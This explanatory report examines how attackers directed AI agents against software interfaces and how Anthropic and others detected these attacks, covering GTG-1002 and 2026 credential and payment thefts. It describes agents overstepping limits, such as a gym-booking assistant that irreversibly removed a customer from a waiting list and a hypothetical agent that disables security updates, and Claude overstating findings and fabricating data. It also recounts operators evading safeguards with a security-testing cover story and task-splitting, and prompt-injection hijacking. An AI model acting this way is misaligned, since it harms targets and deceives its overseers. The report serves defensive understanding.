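# Misuse of AI agents to exploit software interfaces, and how AI labs detect and report it

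## What does it mean to use an AI agent to exploit a software interface?

Using an AI agent to exploit a software interface means directing an AI model that can act through tools to take data from another organisation's computer system, or perform actions there, in ways the organisation never meant to allow. Spies, thieves and political activists have all tried it. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Many of the individual requests in such an operation can look ordinary. Knowing how programs send each other requests, and what an agent adds to a model, helps explain why.

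### Interfaces, calls and credentials

A software interface, or API (application programming interface), is the defined set of requests that one program can send to another for data or actions. For example, a weather app on a phone gets its forecasts by sending a request to a weather service's API, then displays the reply. Programmers refer to each request as a call.

An API consists of endpoints, each of which handles one kind of request. One might return a customer's record, and another might change the customer's address. *Guidelines for API Protection for Cloud-Native Systems* (Chandramouli and Butcher, 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a program called a gateway that often sits in front of many endpoints. The gateway receives calls, applies common rules such as a limit on how many calls one caller may make, and passes each call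 to the service that answers it. Companies deliver nearly all online software through APIs, but most do not have a full list of their own APIs. Test interfaces go undocumented, and old ones stay switched on because some program still uses them.

A call usually carries a credential, which is a password, key or token that the receiving system accepts as proof of who is calling. An API key, for example, identifies a customer's program to a service. The system checks who the caller is, which is called authentication, and whether that caller may do or see a particular thing, which is called authorization. A hotel receptionist who looks at a guest's passport is performing authentication, and a room lock that opens only for that guest's card is performing authorization.

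These checks fail separately. A thief with a stolen key passes authentication without trouble, because the key is real. An honest customer may log in properly and then be able to open a stranger's account, because the service checked the login and never checked whose account it was. Chandramouli and Butcher sort failures of authorization into three kinds:

- **Missing:** the system makes no check on the individual record, as in older systems where anyone inside the company network counted as trusted.
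- **Incorrect:** the system makes a check but looks at the wrong user, the wrong permission or the wrong record.
- **Insufficient:** the caller may rightly see the record, but the record also contains fields, such as internal notes, that this caller should not see.

Three of the ten entries in the industry's best-known list of API risks concern authorization. To address these risks, Chandramouli and Butcher recommend checking every call, whether it comes from inside or outside the organisation, to confirm that both the program sending it and the user the program acts for are authorized.

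### How permitted calls add up to an attack

An interface can be exploited even if it checks every call correctly. Suppose a membership site with 140,000 members lets any member look up another, so that members can find each other, and returns one record per lookup. The site allows every lookup, so a member who looks up all 140,000 people gets the entire membership list, which the site's owners would have refused to hand over.

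No single call in that example broke a rule. Authentication worked, and so did the authorization check on each record. The site lacked any control on the calls taken together, such as a cap on lookups per member or an alert when one account looks up member after member. Enumeration is the security term for listing a system's contents piece by piece, and Chandramouli and Butcher include it among the ways APIs leak business data. They also write more generally that a call may do exactly what the business intended, while "automation creates avenues for abuse by malicious users".

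The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which maintains the list of ten risks, gave this kind of abuse its own entry in 2023. A10 Networks' *Unrestricted Access to Sensitive Business Flows*, a security vendor's guide to the entry, says that the same API behaviour can be acceptable in one industry and a serious risk in another. A shop may not mind a price-comparison service reading its whole catalogue, but a political party would strongly object to a stranger reading its whole membership list. A gateway therefore cannot apply one universal limit on lookups, and somebody who knows the business has to choose the limit.

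The number in the example comes from a real theft. Anthropic found that a French-speaking activist used AI agents in spring 2026 to query a search endpoint on a political campaign platform and took about 140,000 records, which included people's political opinions. Anthropic describes the endpoint as "exposed", so it may have lacked a check that the imaginary site has.

An agent can also chain different kinds of calls, using a name or number from one reply to make the next call. Splitting the work into small steps can hide its purpose from the AI model as well as from the target. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attackers, labeled GTG-1002, whose software broke intrusions into tasks that each "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation".

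### How an agent works

An AI agent receives a goal and a set of tools and keeps working until it reaches the goal or hits a limit, whereas a chatbot replies to a question with text and stops. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes agents as typically just language models "using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop".

In each turn of the loop, the model reads the goal and a description of each available tool and its inputs. It then writes a structured request to use one of the tools. The model only produces text, so ordinary software has to extract the request, run the tool and return the result to the model. The model reads the result and chooses what to do next. For example, if an API call returns an error message about a badly formatted date, the model can correct the date and try again.

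That last step separates an agent from an ordinary script. Anthropic uses "workflow" for systems in which programmers fix the path in advance, and "agent" for those in which the model directs its own steps. This freedom makes agents more expensive to run, and an early mistake can compound in later steps.

Engineers call the software around the model scaffolding. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) defines an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus scaffolding that equips it with tools. Scaffolding can also keep notes, so that work can resume the next day where it stopped, and split a large job among several sub-agents that work at the same time. Orchestration means using an agent to plan, order and run the stages of an operation, which requires much more of the system than helping with one stage. *A Survey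 of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) sets out a scale of autonomy that runs from a single reply, through the use of tools along preset lines, to a system that plans, acts and learns continuously. Behaviour becomes harder to predict and audit as autonomy increases. The survey also stresses that the technology is dual use, because the planning, memory and tools that let an agent investigate security alerts for a defender serve an attacker equally well.

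Tools commonly connect to the model through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. The MCP specification defines three parts. The host is the AI application, the client is a connector inside it, and the server is a program that offers data or tools, such as a tool that searches a database. A tool's maker can write one server that works with many AI applications. The standard moved to a body under the Linux Foundation in December 2025, and its largest revision, on July 28, 2026, tightened the handling of authorization, among other changes (McCaffrey, 2026, *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*).

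MCP's safety principles require the host to get the user's consent before running any tool, but according to the specification, the protocol cannot enforce this and application developers are responsible for it. This consent protects users from their own agents, but it doesn't protect a target when the user is the attacker, because the attacker consents to every tool call.

### The path of a single call

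An agent-run attack on an API normally involves three separate interfaces. The attacker's program sends the goal to the AI developer's API, identifying itself with an API key or an account. The model replies through the same API with a request to use a tool. The attacker's scaffolding passes that request to the tool, perhaps over MCP. The tool then calls the target's API with whatever credential the attacker holds for that system, and the response returns to the model along the same path.

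In news stories, "stolen API keys" can mean either keys that give access to the target's data or keys that let the attacker use an AI model at somebody else's expense.

This arrangement also splits the evidence between the AI developer and the target. The developer's systems handle the goal, the tool requests and the results, because the model cannot work without them, but the developer has no direct way to tell whether the target gave the user permission. Professional testers attack systems with their owners' consent, and their requests can look the same. The target's staff know whom they have authorized, but they see only a series of calls and credentials, which may not show that a model chose the calls. The link between the model and its tools may run entirely on the attacker's own computer, where neither the developer nor the target can see it. If the attacker also runs a downloaded model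 on that computer, no AI developer sees any of the activity.

### What the agent changes

A person copying the membership list by hand, at twenty seconds a lookup, would need about 97 eight-hour days. A simple script making ten calls a second would finish in under four hours. Scripts have done this kind of repetitive work for decades, so it isn't what an agent adds.

The agent takes over the skilled work around the script. It finds the endpoint, reads its documentation, writes the code, works out why it fails and sorts through the results. Anthropic reports that one attacker used Claude to identify, understand and use a software vendor's developer and authentication APIs. Other operators gave the model a credential and a general aim, and often did not understand the systems they were stealing from.

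Anthropic concludes that AI "has collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-backed groups and individuals. It uses the term uplift for how much more harm an actor does with AI than without it, and judges uplift by speed, scale and depth. The cases show small groups and lone operators running campaigns against many victims. It is harder to say how much the model contributed, because nobody can rerun the same campaign without it and because Anthropic chose the most notable cases it had found.

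An agent exploits a weakness that is already in the software, even if nobody knew about it before. Any patient member could have copied the imaginary membership list on the day the lookup feature opened, and a cap on lookups would stop both a script and an agent. Agents do change which weaknesses are worth an attacker's effort. An obscure interface with odd rules and poor documentation used to be partly protected because it was tedious to work out. Chandramouli and Butcher dismissed obscurity as a form of security, but still advised organisations to make their internal details hard to discover. If Anthropic is right that agents make unfamiliar systems easy to understand, that advice now delays attackers less than it did.

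### Attacks, hijackings and agents that overstep

News coverage of "rogue" or "weaponised" agents often conflates three different kinds of event. In this report, misuse means a directed attack, in which the person controlling the agent wants the harm, even if they have lied to the model about the purpose.

In a hijacking, the attacker takes control of someone else's agent, and the agent's owner is a victim. The usual technique is prompt injection, in which an outsider places instructions in an email, web page or other material that the agent will read, and the agent follows them. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand cyber security agencies, describes a hypothetical purchasing agent with broad access to a company's finances and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the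 agent relies on and uses it to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took every action. Specialists call this pattern the "confused deputy".

An agent can also overstep when nobody involved is malicious. The same guidance gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime that disables security updates because they require a restart. Researchers call this specification gaming, which means achieving the stated goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In a real case in August 2026, an AI assistant altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules permitted, and removed another customer from a waiting list, according to an ABC News report that the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) summarised. The user had not approved the removal, and the agent could not undo it. OpenAI's published reports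 of its own agents misbehaving also mostly describe this kind of problem.

NIST made a similar distinction in January 2026, when it asked for evidence on agent security. It sought comments on hijacking and on uncompromised models that misbehave, but excluded general comments on "the misuse of AI agent systems to carry out cyberattacks".

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Closing the account that runs an agent may stop a directed attack, but if the agent was hijacked, it punishes the victim. Narrow permissions limit the damage that a hijacked or overstepping agent can do, but an attacker sets his own agent's permissions. One operation can involve more than one of these events. A Russian-speaking criminal whom Anthropic calls GTG-50020 directed his own agents against various companies, and also planted instructions in an AI vendor's automated testing system, which then exposed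 the keys it held. The target's logs may not show which kind of event occurred. The gym's booking system accepted changes that broke its rules, and its records would have looked much the same if the customer had asked for those changes.

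## What did the first disclosed agent-run intrusions show?

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used an AI agent to steal organisations' data and then threatened to release it. The agent was Anthropic's Claude Code, which writes and runs programs on the user's computer. Anthropic calls the operator GTG-2002 and the method "vibe hacking", a play on "vibe coding", in which people let a model write software from loose instructions.

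The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The operator had no particular victims in mind. Claude Code scanned thousands of devices that let staff log in to their employers' networks remotely, and the operator attacked where it found a weak one. The agent then helped to collect passwords, extract records and sort them. It studied the victims' finances to work out how much each could pay, and drafted the ransom notes. Most of the demands ran from $75,000 to $500,000 in bitcoin. A standing instruction file described all this to the model as authorised security testing.

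Anthropic's descriptions of the agent's independence in this case have varied. In August it wrote that Claude had made tactical and strategic decisions, including which data to take. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", in an interview quoted in OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. Three months later, Anthropic compared the case with a newer one and wrote that humans had "remained very much in the loop". Both descriptions can be true, because a person can direct an operation step by step and still let the model carry out each step. But they show that a word like "autonomous" can cover different degrees of human involvement, and the description of the newer case relied heavily on that word.

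### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic's monitoring detected suspicious activity on Claude Code. Over the next ten days, the company investigated its extent, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with authorities. It concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002, was responsible. The group had targeted roughly 30 entities, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and published its account on November 13.

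Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous capabilities, gave more detail a month later in sworn testimony at a congressional hearing (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). Graham said Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first offensive activity it could confirm. The group had spread its work over many accounts and routed it through a private network that hid where it came from.

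The operators had built a framework around Claude Code that kept track of each intrusion, divided the work among sub-agents and fed the results of one step into the next. MCP servers connected the model to network scanners, password crackers and other open-source tools that professional security testers use. Anthropic divides the operation into six phases.

| Phase | What the agent did | What people did |
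|---|---|---|
| 1. Setup | Began surveying several targets at once | Built the framework, chose the targets and persuaded Claude that the work was defensive |
| 2. Reconnaissance | Catalogued services and endpoints, and studied how systems checked logins | Very little |
| 3. Finding flaws | Looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and tested it | Approved the move to active exploitation |
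| 4. Credentials | Collected credentials inside the network and worked out which systems accepted them | Reviewed the credentials and authorised access to sensitive systems |
| 5. Data collection | Queried databases, extracted records and sorted them by intelligence value | Approved what to take away |
| 6. Documentation | Recorded the services, credentials and data it had found | Apparently handed the continuing access to other teams |

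In Anthropic's example of phase 3, the agent worked for roughly one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In its example of phase 5, the agent worked for roughly two to six hours and the person for five to twenty minutes. In a shorter summary of the case, Anthropic estimates that each campaign needed perhaps four to six critical human decisions.

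Software interfaces mattered most in phases 3 and 4. The flaw in the phase 3 example was a server-side request forgery, which lets an outsider make a server send requests on the outsider's behalf. Other machines on the network may accept those requests unless they check internal calls too, as Chandramouli and Butcher advise. In phase 4, the agent tried stolen credentials against internal APIs, databases and logging systems. Authentication could not stop it when the credentials were genuine. Somebody had earlier left authentication certificates in configuration files that an intruder could read. The target's staff could in principle have noticed the unusual pattern of one credential being tried against many unrelated systems.

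### What "80 to 90 percent" measures

The most widely repeated claim about GTG-1002 is that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. Anthropic's investigators could not watch the operators, so they inferred the split from the tempo, volume and patterns of activity in Claude's usage records. At the operation's peak, Claude received thousands of requests, often several a second, too fast for a person to have typed. The model also took in far more data than it wrote out. Anthropic reads this as a sign that Claude was analysing stolen material, because explaining things to a person would have produced more text.

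Anthropic's summary originally gave the peak rate as thousands of requests per second, but the next day Anthropic corrected this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second", which may be a thousand times slower. The corrected rate is still too fast for a person, but the group was attacking several targets in parallel, so individual sessions may not have been especially fast. For example, thirty sessions that each sent one request every ten seconds would together send three per second.

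The speed of the requests is also limited evidence of autonomy. It shows that nobody typed them by hand, but an ordinary script could send them just as fast without making any decisions. The transcripts would show whether Claude chose each action or followed a fixed list. Anthropic has the transcripts and presumably relied on them, but it did not publish any.

It is also unclear what the figure is a percentage of. In the full report, it refers to "tactical" work, in the summary to the whole campaign, and in Graham's written testimony to the campaign's tasks. Choosing the targets and building the framework were a large part of the campaign, but they would add very little to a count of tactical steps. A count also gives every step the same weight. In Anthropic's two timed examples, the person's share of the total time works out at between about 1 and 14 percent, but those few minutes included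 the decisions to break in and to take the data.

Graham also gave the House Committee on Homeland Security a "preliminary estimate" that Claude had done the work of a ten-person team managed by one operator. This is probably the same figure in another form. If an operator does only a tenth of the tasks, the operation can complete ten times as many as that person could alone. At 80 percent automation, it can complete five times as many, so the ten-person estimate matches the top of the range.

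In its summary, Anthropic called the case the first documented large-scale cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention". The House Committee on Homeland Security called it "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous" in the press release announcing its hearing, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025). The committee's wording fits the evidence better. Graham testified that the attack still needed a human operator at several decision points, and a person approved every shift from reconnaissance to intrusion or theft.

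### Harmless-looking tasks and false results

The operators got past Claude's training by telling it that it was working for a legitimate security firm on defensive tests, and by splitting the attacks into small tasks that each looked legitimate. At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner asked whether the attackers had in effect told the model that they wanted help protecting themselves. Graham said that this was one component of the attack and one of the key issues with cybersecurity. Magaziner then said that a request to look for vulnerabilities should raise an immediate flag. But defenders make the same request, so a developer that always blocked it would block them too.

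Splitting up the work explains Claude's cooperation in some phases better than in others. A professional tester might scan a network or test a password, but has little reason to sort a client's records by their value to an intelligence service. Anthropic also reports that Claude kept its context over several days and wrote comprehensive accounts of the attacks, which is hard to reconcile with the statement that it worked without seeing the broader malicious purpose. Perhaps the cover story mattered more than the splitting, and Claude saw much of the operation but took it for a test. Anthropic does not say how much each trick contributed.

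Claude also misreported its own results. It claimed to have credentials that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The full report says that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data", so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

These errors weaken the 80 to 90 percent figure as a measure of what the attackers gained, because it includes the agent's worthless work. They also made the investigation harder, because a report of a break-in is poor evidence that one happened when it comes from an agent known to invent successes. Anthropic says it validated the handful of intrusions it counts, but does not explain how.

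### The critics' case

Security researchers criticized the report almost as soon as it appeared, and some doubted that an agent could do what Anthropic described. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Dan Tentler, the founder of the security firm Phobos Group, asked why the models "give these attackers what they want 90% of the time" when other users got flattery, refusals and nonsense. He misread the figure, which is the agent's share of the work, not the share of requests that Claude granted. But the underlying doubt was reasonable. Legitimate security workers were reporting only incremental gains from AI, and heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* pointed out that existing packages for AI-run security testing still needed a great deal of human expertise.

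In September 2026, Anthropic reported that GTG-1002's way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, and that anyone could download frameworks that reproduce much of the scaffolding. It is therefore no longer plausible to dismiss the November account on the grounds that agents can't work this way. However, this evidence also comes from Anthropic, and it cannot show how much the agent did a year earlier.

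#### Old tools and few successes

Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, objected that the attackers "aren't inventing something new". Ars Technica reported that many researchers compared the advance to Metasploit, a toolkit for exploiting known flaws that has been in use for decades without making hackers much more dangerous.

Anthropic does not dispute these facts. Its November report said that the group relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source tools, and Graham told Congress that the campaign produced no fundamentally new techniques. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), by Guru, Moix and Klein of Anthropic, later compared GTG-1002 with other banned accounts using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. GTG-1002 had used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of accounts that Anthropic considered medium risk. The paper still gave GTG-1002 its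 highest risk score because of the way the group's agent chained the techniques together.

The disagreement is therefore about whether chaining matters. It might, because Metasploit runs the exploit a person selects and the person then has to work out what to do next, whereas GTG-1002's agent worked out most of the next steps itself, on several networks at once. Beaumont also argued that the operational impact "should likely be zero", since existing detection software already recognises the tools. That may be true for organisations with good detection, but many don't have it, and they may have been safe until then mainly because no skilled attacker had time for them.

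The low success rate is harder to interpret. Ars Technica asked what use the automation was if so few attacks worked, and whether a more traditional, human-led campaign would have done better. Graham conceded that most of the attempts had failed. But a method that fails against most targets can still be worthwhile if each attempt takes its operator only a few minutes. Anthropic has not published how many intrusions succeeded or how many hours the operators spent, including the time they took to build the framework, and both numbers are needed to settle the question. Guru and colleagues added that the victims included government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries, which makes the successes more serious.

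#### A developer with an interest in the story

Other critics questioned Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. When the report alarmed Senator Chris Murphy, LeCun told him he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning companies that want regulation to favor them. The technology news site The Stack reported these remarks. According to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025), the researcher Daniel Card called the report "marketing guff", although he also called AI "a super boost".

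Anthropic said it published the case to help industry, government and researchers strengthen their defences. It argued that the abilities the attackers misused also make Claude valuable to defenders, and said its own investigators had relied heavily on Claude to analyse the data.

The company later used the case politically. Graham cited it when asking Congress for more government-led testing of models, better channels for sharing threat intelligence and more support for defenders. He also used it to argue for keeping restrictions on the export of advanced chips to China. A well-known researcher known as The Grugq had asked why Chinese hackers needed Anthropic if China was doing so well at AI. Graham indirectly answered this in his written testimony, saying that American models were the best available because the chip restrictions had held China back.

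Graham's main requests did not include limits on open models, so they lend little support to LeCun's specific accusation. LeCun also had an interest in the dispute, since Meta competed with Anthropic and released open models. The report includes facts that a marketing department would have left out. Attackers used Anthropic's flagship coding product for espionage, its safeguards did not stop the campaign from starting, and the model was unreliable at the job. Anthropic's interest in the story is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it does not show that the story is false.

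#### Missing evidence

Critics' most common complaint was that nobody outside Anthropic could check the report, which a consultant known as Kostas T summed up as "90% Flex 10% Value". Companies that investigate attacks usually publish indicators of compromise, technical traces such as network addresses and file fingerprints that let others search their own systems for the same intruder. Anthropic published none, and Beaumont suggested that the company did not want to be "called out".

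A security specialist called djnn listed what such a report would normally contain, including the attackers' tools, their addresses and a mapping to MITRE ATT&CK. djnn also asked how an organisation's response team was supposed to recognise an AI agent on its network. BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical details and got no reply. The Stack pointed out that the security firm Volexity had published indicators a month earlier for another group it believed was using AI.

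Graham testified that Anthropic had shared technical indicators privately with partners, including other AI developers with which it has agreements. He also gave the reasons for blaming China: the network that hid the group's traffic pointed there, the targets matched known Chinese interests, and the operators kept Chinese working hours, with lunch breaks, and took Chinese national holidays off. Sworn testimony carries more weight than a company's web page, but the evidence behind it remains private. Other descriptions are more cautious. Anthropic's September 2026 report refers to a "suspected" state-sponsored campaign, and the group's MITRE ATT&CK entry describes a "likely China nexus" actor.

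That entry supplies the mapping djnn wanted, but it doesn't corroborate Anthropic's account because it is based on it. The September 2026 report includes indicators for several newer cases, and Microsoft had independently described the methods used in one of them. This makes Anthropic's threat reporting in general more credible, but neither Graham's testimony nor the 2026 publications added public indicators for GTG-1002 or named a victim.

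An organisation that suspects it was among the thirty therefore still cannot search its records for traces of the group, unless Anthropic or one of its partners has contacted it. Basic facts about the targets also remain uncertain. At the hearing, Magaziner described an attack on American organisations, whereas Graham wrote in a statement that the targets were foreign governments and global companies.

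## How have attackers used agents against interfaces in 2026?

Attackers in 2026 used agents mainly against weaknesses defenders had known about for years. They logged in with stolen credentials, requested records that an interface should not have given them, tricked people into approving access, altered the records behind payments, and broke into unpatched software. The disclosed cases differ more in how much of this work the agents did alone and how much the attackers took than in the methods used.

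Most of the details come from Anthropic's September 2026 report. Google's threat researchers and CERT-In, India's national agency for responding to cyberattacks, have published others. These sources rarely name victims, but they usually describe what the attackers took and sometimes how long the theft lasted, which Anthropic never did for GTG-1002.

### Stolen credentials that still worked

GTG-50014 is Anthropic's label for several criminals it suspects are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing large amounts of data and threatening to publish it unless the victim pays. The criminals had their own tools and ways of working, but their methods and aims were similar enough that Anthropic treated them as one operation.

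Most of the criminals' intrusions began with an exposed or stolen credential. One French-speaking operator used ten rented cloud computers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search their code for keys and passwords. Programmers sometimes write a credential into an app so that it can call the company's API, and anyone who takes the app apart can read it. A second system collected software developers' access tokens. Most of the confirmed breaches that Anthropic links to this operator began with credentials from these two collections.

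The agents mattered more after the login, when Claude explored the victim's systems, wrote and ran programs, and repeated this until it had what the operator wanted. Anthropic describes these results:

| Victim | What the operators got | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A software provider | Data from roughly 200 of its customer organisations, then over 2,100 sets of login tokens from more than 40 of its customers' systems | About 34 hours for the tokens |
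| A second software provider | Data from thousands of customer organisations | Not given |
| A technology provider | More than a terabyte, including millions of payment card records and hundreds of thousands of national identifiers | Not given |
| An airline | Access to systems holding tens of millions of passenger records | Not given |
| An energy company | By the operators' own account, remote control over electric-car chargers in customers' homes | Not given |
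| An enterprise software company | Bulk data | Hours from first access |
| An unnamed company | Full administrative control of its cloud systems, starting from one developer token | Roughly three hours |

Some rows may describe the same victim, since Anthropic names none of them.

Software providers are attractive targets because they hold their customers' data and often credentials for their customers' systems. When a user logs in, a service issues a token so the user doesn't have to re-enter the password for every call. Whoever holds the token can usually make calls as that user. The 2,100 token sets gave the criminals a possible way into more than 40 organisations whose own defences had not failed.

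Anthropic says agents did nearly all the work in that case. The 2,100 tokens came from a copy of the provider's store of active sessions, so their number mostly reflects how many sessions were in the store, not how much work the agents did. Copying a store with ten times as many sessions might have taken little extra effort.

The three-hour escalation depended on using one credential to get others. A developer's token may give access to a system that stores more credentials, some of which may have broader permissions. The operators also created new credentials, so a victim who revoked the stolen one did not necessarily lock them out.

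One attacker got into the second software provider through a flaw in its website, then used Claude to create privileged tokens and build programs that exported many customers' data at once. The attacker claimed that two of the companies they had robbed and were extorting also paid them bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000, which are rewards for reporting security flaws.

GTG-20006, a Russian espionage operation, also relied on working credentials. Anthropic says its activity is consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group. The group used stolen administrator credentials at three or more companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels, and redirected guests' traffic to its own servers to try to infect their phones and laptops. It was particularly interested in people connected with Ukraine. Microsoft had described the same method in July 2026, making this one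 of the few cases with outside support. In another intrusion, the group stole credentials for a North African government technology authority's remote-access system. From there it took over the authority's central account server and copied more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on over half a million companies.

#### Harvesting credentials in under six hours

Google found that a criminal had also used agents to collect credentials in the second quarter of 2026, and reported the case in the September edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a quarterly series on attackers' use of AI. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* says the attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems and set up a group of agents there. The attacker supplied an AI coding chatbot, a simple prompt and a set of written instructions.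 The agents then searched for vulnerable systems, fixed errors as they arose and changed network addresses without further help. Planning, building and running the campaign took less than six hours, and it compromised thousands of credentials belonging to other organisations.

The agents' calls came from the first victim's cloud, so other targets saw traffic from a legitimate company. A defender who blocks only addresses with a bad reputation would have let it through. According to CyberInsider, Google's researchers saw nothing new in the hacking techniques but considered the case important because the agents worked quickly and independently.

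Criminals sort stolen credentials because some may give little access, so thousands of credentials do not necessarily lead to thousands of break-ins. CyberInsider also reports that Google found a server, left open by its operator, with an agent-based system that could organise and check more than 23,800 harvested secrets. Many of the GTG-50014 operators similarly tested stolen credentials before using or selling them.

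### Records that the interface should have refused

An attacker doesn't need a stolen password if an interface fails to check who may see a record. GTG-20006 found authorization flaws of this kind in the APIs of camera-streaming services and used them to list the services' users and collect tokens that opened the users' live video. The services apparently didn't check who was entitled to watch each camera or stop one caller from looking up many users.

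Anthropic does not say how many cameras the group could watch, whose they were, how long the work took or what the agent contributed. Claude probably helped, since the group used AI at every stage of its operations, but Anthropic credits the discovery of the flaws only to "the actor".

The division of labour is clearer in the theft of about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform, where the activist, whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029, picked the target and the agents did the lookups. Anthropic doesn't say how long this took. Agents probably mattered more in other parts of the activist's campaign, which targeted European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and the software companies that serve them.

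In those parts, a framework directed sub-agents that studied each target before and after login, reviewed its code and checked suspected flaws that different AI models had reported. Claude also helped the activist exploit a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, which runs a large share of the world's websites. The flaw gave the activist an administrator account without valid credentials on at least four victims' sites.

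The activist took an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of databases, including records of party donors and members, payment data and students' applications, some from minors. The activist also took a mailbox of 15,000 messages, combined the stolen data with tens of millions of rows from older breaches, including national health identifiers, and published a dark web search service where anyone could look up people linked to the targeted political movement by name. Adding the same people's phone numbers and health identifiers made the membership list more dangerous. The platform that lost the list could not have prevented the earlier breaches, but its search endpoint supplied information on people's political opinions.

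Models may find some missing checks more easily than others. In the May 2026 edition of its tracker, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that leading models struggled with large companies' complex authorization rules but were much better at noticing when one part of a program contradicts another. Google's example was a flaw in a popular system administration tool, which criminals planned to exploit in a mass attack. A programmer had built in an exception that let someone with a valid password skip the tool's second login step. Google has high confidence that a model helped to discover and exploit the flaw. The criminals' code contained textbook-style explanations and a severity score that the model had apparently made up. Google alerted the tool's maker, and the warning may have prevented the attack.

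If Google was right, an agent is more likely to find an endpoint with no check than one that misapplies a complicated rule. Newer models may have narrowed that difference since May.

### Sign-ins and payments that people approved

GTG-20006 got into cloud email mainly by persuading targets to approve sign-ins that the group had started. It used a feature that lets people sign in on a device without a convenient keyboard, such as a television, by confirming the sign-in on another device. Once a target confirmed, the service issued genuine tokens to the attackers. They had not stolen a password, and the login system had worked as designed.

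AI-driven workflows researched and registered web addresses for the phishing campaign, sent the emails and watched for recipients who fell for them. The agents also ran commands inside victims' systems and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Scheduled jobs renewed the stolen tokens and collected files from victims' cloud storage with no operator present. The group also used AI to register its own devices with the victims' organisations so that it could keep its access. Human operators chose each target and otherwise mainly refined the workflows' instructions. The group obtained mail from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office, a military education institute and a regional intergovernmental body.

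The group abused a similar WhatsApp feature that lets users link other devices to their accounts. It linked its own devices to the victims' accounts, suppressed the read receipts that might have alerted the owners, and exported conversations in Russian and Ukrainian. The targets included at least two former high-level Ukrainian officials.

Agents also helped the group stay hidden by monitoring whether security products recognised its malware. When a product did, the agents altered and rebuilt the malware until that product no longer detected it. Anthropic argues that this reverses the usual economics, in which each new detection forces the attacker to spend time and money. It qualifies the claim with "at least in theory" and does not report how often the rebuilt malware succeeded.

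#### Unauthorised payments in India

In November 2026, CERT-In warned that attackers had used AI in thefts from companies that handle payments. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) lists the victims as banks and other financial firms, technology companies that support government-linked payments, and platforms that pay vendors or partners. The attackers altered business records or approval arrangements, then let the normal payment process run. For example, if a thief changes the bank account number in a supplier's record, the next payment to that supplier goes to the thief, even if every manager who approves it is honest.

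CERT-In contrasted this with attacks on payment APIs. A payment API that checked every caller perfectly would still have sent the money, because the caller was entitled to send it. The missing control was an independent check on changes to the records. The attack resembles the theft of a membership list through permitted lookups, except that the attacker abuses a company's procedure as well as its software.

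CERT-In did not say how much money the attackers took or who they were, and none of the methods it listed for the payment thefts requires AI. Its details about agents came from separate searches for intruders in companies, universities and government bodies, where it found groups of agents that worked in parallel and changed their approach after an error or a blocked attempt. The warning is therefore good evidence that thieves are abusing payment procedures, but weaker evidence that agents made those thefts possible.

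Another Indian warning, earlier the same month, did concern payment APIs. Free Press Journal's *I4C, CERT-In Warn Banks And Fintech Firms Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks* describes attackers who exploited vulnerable systems and payment APIs to make unauthorised transactions worth tens of millions of rupees. I4C, the government's cybercrime coordination centre, said the attackers got in through unpatched software or badly configured servers. It is unclear whether the two warnings were based on any of the same incidents.

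CERT-In has also made one of the few direct comparisons between attacks with and without agents. The Hacker News quotes it as finding that agents cut the time from first access to final impact "from days to a few hours" in a financially motivated campaign against Indian organisations. Anthropic offers no such comparison for GTG-50014, and ShinyHunters was carrying out large thefts before its affiliates had capable agents. But CERT-In's finding makes it more plausible that the three-hour escalation was faster than a human crew's would have been.

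### Flaws that already had a patch

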